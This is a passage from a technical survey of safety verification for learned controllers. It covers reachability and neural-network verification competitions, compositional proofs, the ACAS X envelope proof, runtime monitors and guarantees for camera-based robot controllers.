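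Such bounds seem achievable for braking on ordinary roads, but they may not be for people's behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian could step into the road 5 m ahead at any moment, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². To be sure of stopping, it could drive no faster than about 17 km/h along any street with a pavement. Allowing higher speeds would require assuming that pedestrians behave predictably, and some do not. Before setting such bounds for AI systems that act through text or software, engineers would have to decide which quantities correspond to position and speed.

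Operating data could settle the question for a particular environment. Engineers would publish the equations and all the bounds in advance, run the monitors on real roads, and count how often the motion or the sensor errors exceeded those bounds. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in a million hours, a fleet would need about 3 million hours without a violation. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day could do that in 300 days. The fleet would need a second, more accurate set of instruments to check its sensors. Engineers would also need to record any collision in which every monitor had passed, since such a collision would point to something missing from the model.

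The cars would also have to drive at normal speeds during this test. If they could stay within their bounds only by driving very slowly, the critics would be right about that environment. The cruise-control and highway experiments cannot settle this question because they all took place in simulators.

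## How far each kind of guarantee reaches as systems grow

Researchers also disagree about whether these guarantees can be extended to the systems people now train. Lindemann and colleagues use statistical methods for such systems, while Platzer relies on symbolic proof. Both can be right, because a system can be large in several ways, and a method that handles one may fail on another. The system may have many state variables, a controller with many parameters, a long operating time or a wide range of starting states.

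### Closed loops with up to 12 state variables

Every year, the ARCH workshop runs a friendly competition for tools that calculate the reachable sets of machines controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The largest benchmarks, an aeroplane and a quadrotor, each have 12 state variables. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

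The table lists how long the tools took to prove some of the requirements. A dash means a tool gave no proof for the full set of starting states.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
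| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | – | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | – | – | – | – |

Together, the tools proved or refuted the requirements of ten benchmarks, though for VerticalCAS they fixed the pilot's response in advance. The two unresolved benchmarks have only four state variables each. The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof must cover 500 decisions, each of which can enlarge the calculated set. The quadrotor's proof covers only 50. CORA did prove the cart-pole's requirement after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the starting set's volume.

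The quadrotor result is also narrower than its 12 state variables suggest, because six of them start at exactly zero. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after the ranges of the other six were made 100 times smaller, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CROWN-Reach covered the full set by dividing it into 1,024 boxes.

In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this nonlinear requirement. The size of the starting set probably matters too, since JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds.

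Robust training, which updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points, can make a network much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA took 181 times as long on the one with ordinary training as on the one with robust training.

The competition leaves out most of what the previous section discussed. The controllers receive the exact state, almost none of the benchmarks include a disturbance, and no requirement extends beyond 40 seconds. The timing of the controller's decisions can also change whether a requirement holds. immrax, which models the network as acting continuously, refuted a pendulum requirement that the other three tools had proved for a network acting every 0.05 seconds.

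Year-to-year progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. A year later, JuliaReach had cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as before.

### Networks with up to 138 million parameters

In a second competition, VNN-COMP, tools verify networks mostly in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the competition's purpose as an objective comparison of scalability and speed. The results below are from the 2025 edition, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of about 2,700 problems in the regular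 track. The time limits for each benchmark could total at most six hours, so a tool often had less than two minutes per problem.

When researchers first tried to verify the 186 standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some took days and others never finished. In 2025, three verification tools solved all of them within 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems, which were to determine whether changing anywhere from one pixel to all of them could alter the classification. It solved only 125 of 200 problems for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, but that benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases, so the two success rates are not directly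 comparable.

The number of undecided neurons is a better guide. Many of these networks use neurons that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. If the permitted inputs keep a neuron's input on one side of zero, the neuron is linear and easy to handle. Otherwise it is undecided, and the verifier may have to consider both cases, so 20 undecided neurons can produce about a million combinations and 40 about a trillion. Verifiers avoid checking most of these separately by bounding many at once.

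The program ReluSplitter exploits this weakness by rewriting a network to have more undecided neurons while still computing the same function. On a benchmark of rewritten networks and their originals, each with at most 625,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the problems and the next best tool solved 35%.

Some of the reported proofs were wrong. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed, contains 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each, but NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of the false properties and CORA reported proofs of 18. On 200 image-classification problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results must conflict on at least 19 problems. NNV can use conformal prediction on large networks. This method gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which may explain some of these errors.

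The scoring of such conflicts depended on rounding, because some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. NNV won the image benchmark when the organisers required an exact violation, but it came last when they allowed a tolerance of one in a million and marked 19 of its proofs as wrong.

Two small benchmarks come closer to a guarantee for a machine. In one, cersyve, a single network combines a controller, a safety certificate and the dynamics, and the certificate's conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, confirming six certificates and refuting six. It was also the only tool with results on the other benchmark, where it solved all 80 problems about Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The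 quadrotor has six state variables, and the network has 275 parameters.

The quadrotor benchmark uses a small trained network in place of the equations of motion, so that the verifier has to handle only one kind of nonlinearity. The proofs therefore apply to this learned model, and would extend to the quadrotor itself only with a bound on the difference between the two.

A verifier can handle a network with 138 million parameters when checking small changes to one image, but the certificates it checked over a whole state space had only a few thousand. Most of the properties checked for the larger networks also concern a single output rather than what a machine does next.

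### Dividing a system into parts

If a system is too large to verify as a whole, an engineer can sometimes verify its parts. For a convoy of ten cars with two state variables each, a grid with 100 values per variable has 10⁴⁰ cells. If each car reacts only to the one ahead, the engineer can study pairs of cars instead, and the grid for each pair has only 10⁸ cells. If all the cars are identical, a single pair may be enough.

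The results for the parts must then fit together. Suppose each part's deviation from its desired state satisfies

|xᵢ⁺| ≤ 0.5·|xᵢ| + c·|xⱼ|,

where j is the part that influences i. The largest deviation anywhere in the system is then multiplied by at most 0.5 + c at each step. For c = 0.3, it shrinks by at least a fifth every time, whether there are ten parts or ten thousand.

For c = 0.6, the factor is 1.1 and the argument fails, even if the system is stable. For example, let x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ − 0.6x₁. Each step multiplies x₁² + x₂² by 0.61, so both deviations die out, but the bound above can't show this because it ignores the signs of the coefficients. Verifying parts separately therefore suits convoys and road networks better than a robot arm, whose joints strongly affect one another.

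Žikelić and colleagues' method for the nine-room building divides the task into parts, but each certificate still depends on every state variable. The method therefore does not help when the number of variables is the problem.

Samari and colleagues describe another option, a *reduced-order model* with fewer state variables and a bound on how far the real system can differ from it. For instance, an engineer might plan a route as if the quadrotor were a moving point. If the real quadrotor always stays within 0.3 m of that point, keeping the point at least an extra 0.3 m from every obstacle is enough to keep the quadrotor safe. However, this margin rules out narrow gaps that the quadrotor could safely fly through. If the system is random, the bound holds only with some probability.

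Certificates don't require building a finite abstraction. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, writes that programs for making abstractions produce either small ones slowly or large ones quickly. He claims only that certificates have the potential to reduce this problem. His caution is justified, because checking a neural certificate often requires dividing the state space into cells again, as in Kong and colleagues' experiments.

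### ACAS X: proving an envelope instead of the policy

The version of ACAS X for large airliners tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Its developers scored the possible advisories at the points of a grid, and the system interpolates between those scores. Platzer counts half a trillion regions in the resulting policy.

In a 2015 paper, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues, including Platzer, got around the table's size by working out when each advisory is safe instead of modeling the table. They proved the result with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. In their basic model, the other aircraft flies straight, and the pilot accelerates up or down at no less than a stated rate until the aircraft complies with the advisory. A near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

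Suppose the aircraft are 20,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 800 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally only between about 24.4 and 25.6 seconds from now, so only their heights during that time matter. The other aircraft is flying level. Ours is 130 feet above it and descending at 22.5 feet per second. The pilot can accelerate upwards at 8.05 ft/s², a quarter of gravity.

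If the advisory is "do not descend", the aircraft loses 22.5²/(2 × 8.05), or about 31 feet, before it levels off. It then passes 99 feet above the other aircraft, which counts as a near-collision. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, it passes about 600 feet above. A formula can make this comparison for every height, speed and distance at once, regardless of how the table's advice was generated.

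Jeannin and colleagues compared the real system's advisories with their safety condition and found cases where the two conflicted. A conflict does not always lead to a near collision, because a later advisory may correct the first. They then extended the proof to allow for such corrections.

At a million evaluations per second, evaluating the formula half a trillion times would take only about six days. However, checking only grid points misses the states between them, where the system interpolates its advice. Teuber and colleagues avoided this gap for neural versions of the system by verifying the networks over whole regions.

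In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a simple stopping formula predicts the correct verdict in all eight cases, assuming the network tells the pilot to stop descending immediately. The controlled aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending, and it must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds. The tools tried four descent speeds, each with two pilot responses. At 22.5 feet per second, they refuted the requirement for the weaker response of 8.05 ft/s² and proved it for the stronger one of 9.39 ft/s². The formula gives lowest separations of about 98 and 102 feet for these two cases.

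In the refuted cases, the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, so these are not near-collisions. The benchmark checks only the aircraft's heights.

Proving an envelope does not become harder as the policy grows, but the proof gives no information about how well the policy performs.

### Checking only the states that occur

A runtime monitor checks only the states a car visits, so its work grows with driving time rather than with the number of possible states. A car that makes a decision every half second visits 7,200 states in an hour.

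A car without an envelope to check against could calculate its reachable set before each decision. This is nearly practical for a system as small as the cruise-control benchmark, whose controller acts every 0.1 seconds, since immrax took 0.12 seconds to check five seconds of it. CORA took 33 seconds to check the quadrotor, although it would probably be faster if it started from one measured state instead of a wide range.

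Checking only the states the car visits cannot guarantee, before the drive begins, that a safe action will always be available, so the car also needs a proven fallback manoeuvre.

### The methods side by side

The last column lists the largest example among the works discussed so far, which may not be the largest anywhere.

| Kind of guarantee | What engineers must assume | What they obtain | What the cost grows with | Largest example |
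|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | New runs resemble the tested ones | A bound on the chance of failure, with stated confidence | The inverse of the permitted chance of failure | Signalling pathway with about 10⁴⁰ states (Zuliani and colleagues, 2013) |
| Known rate of change | A Lipschitz constant | A result for every state | Cells, exponentially in the number of dimensions | Two dimensions (Grover and colleagues, 2020) |
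| Known form of equation | The terms that may occur, and a noise bound | A result for every state | Unknown coefficients, then the difficulty of the proof | No comparable figure |
| Model learned from data | Smoothness and noise bounds | Bounds on the probability of completing a task | Measurements and cells | Three state variables, 309,092 cells (Skovbekk and colleagues, 2025) |
| Envelope from an explicit model | Equations and disturbance bounds | Safety for unlimited time | Human effort and the size of the formulas | ACAS X, half a trillion regions (Jeannin and colleagues, 2015) |
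| Trained certificate | Dynamics and any noise distribution | Safety or stability for unlimited time, sometimes only with a stated probability | Cells, undecided neurons and the certificate's steepness | Six state variables (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025) |
| Reachable sets | Dynamics and network weights | Safety for a fixed time | Decisions, and the size of the starting set | 12 state variables for five seconds (Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) |
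| Network checked alone | Network weights | A property of the output | Undecided neurons | 138 million parameters (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025) |

The examples in the last column do not form a ranking. Jeannin and colleagues compared a policy with half a trillion regions with their envelope, but their proof concerned a much simpler model. The number of random tests required for the signalling pathway does not depend on how many states it has, which is 10⁴⁰.

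### Cameras and billions of parameters

Many current robot controllers are far larger than anything in these competitions. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024 that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, has seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet16. Besides handling a network of that size, a proof about the whole loop would need to describe which images the camera can produce in each position, and nobody has such a description for an ordinary kitchen.

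One partial solution is to train a second network that generates images. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark in which such a generator feeds an aircraft's taxiing controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, each of which was to determine whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula. The formula can then replace the network in a proof about the aircraft's motion. The guarantee covers the generator and the controller together, so it does not extend to real images that the generator cannot produce, such as one with glare on the lens.

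The other vision benchmarks cover less of the loop:

- In one, a network estimates the distance to a vehicle in a generated image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance requested from the generator. Three tools solved all 21 problems, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. No controller uses the estimate.
- Another checks that a classifier still recognises an object when an indoor robot's camera moves or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved at least 99 of the 100 problems.
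- A third uses a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved for 61 of 72 cases that small disturbances to the image leave at least one correct detection.

Random testing covers the complete loop, including the camera, because it needs no description of the images. If each trial with the robot arm takes a minute, the 299 successful trials needed for a violation probability below 1% take five hours, and the 13,809 needed for the stricter guarantee take almost ten days. But OpenVLA accepts free-form instructions, and nobody knows what distribution future instructions, objects and lighting will come from, so the result applies only to the mixture of tasks the engineers chose to test.

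Qiao Gu, Yuanliang Ju and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction differently in *SAFE*. They train a small detector on the internal signals of models such as OpenVLA to predict whether the robot is about to fail at its task, and set the alarm threshold using recorded successful runs. If new runs resemble the recorded ones, this calibration can bound how often the detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses, which is what matters for safety.

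A filter based on an envelope can also protect a very large controller, since it checks only the proposed movement. AEGIS, a design from late 2025, places a filter built from barrier functions after such a controller to keep a robot arm away from obstacles. The filter guarantees a safe movement only if the obstacle's position is correct. That position comes from cameras, so if the vision system places a glass 10 cm from where it really is, the filter will steer the arm around the wrong spot.
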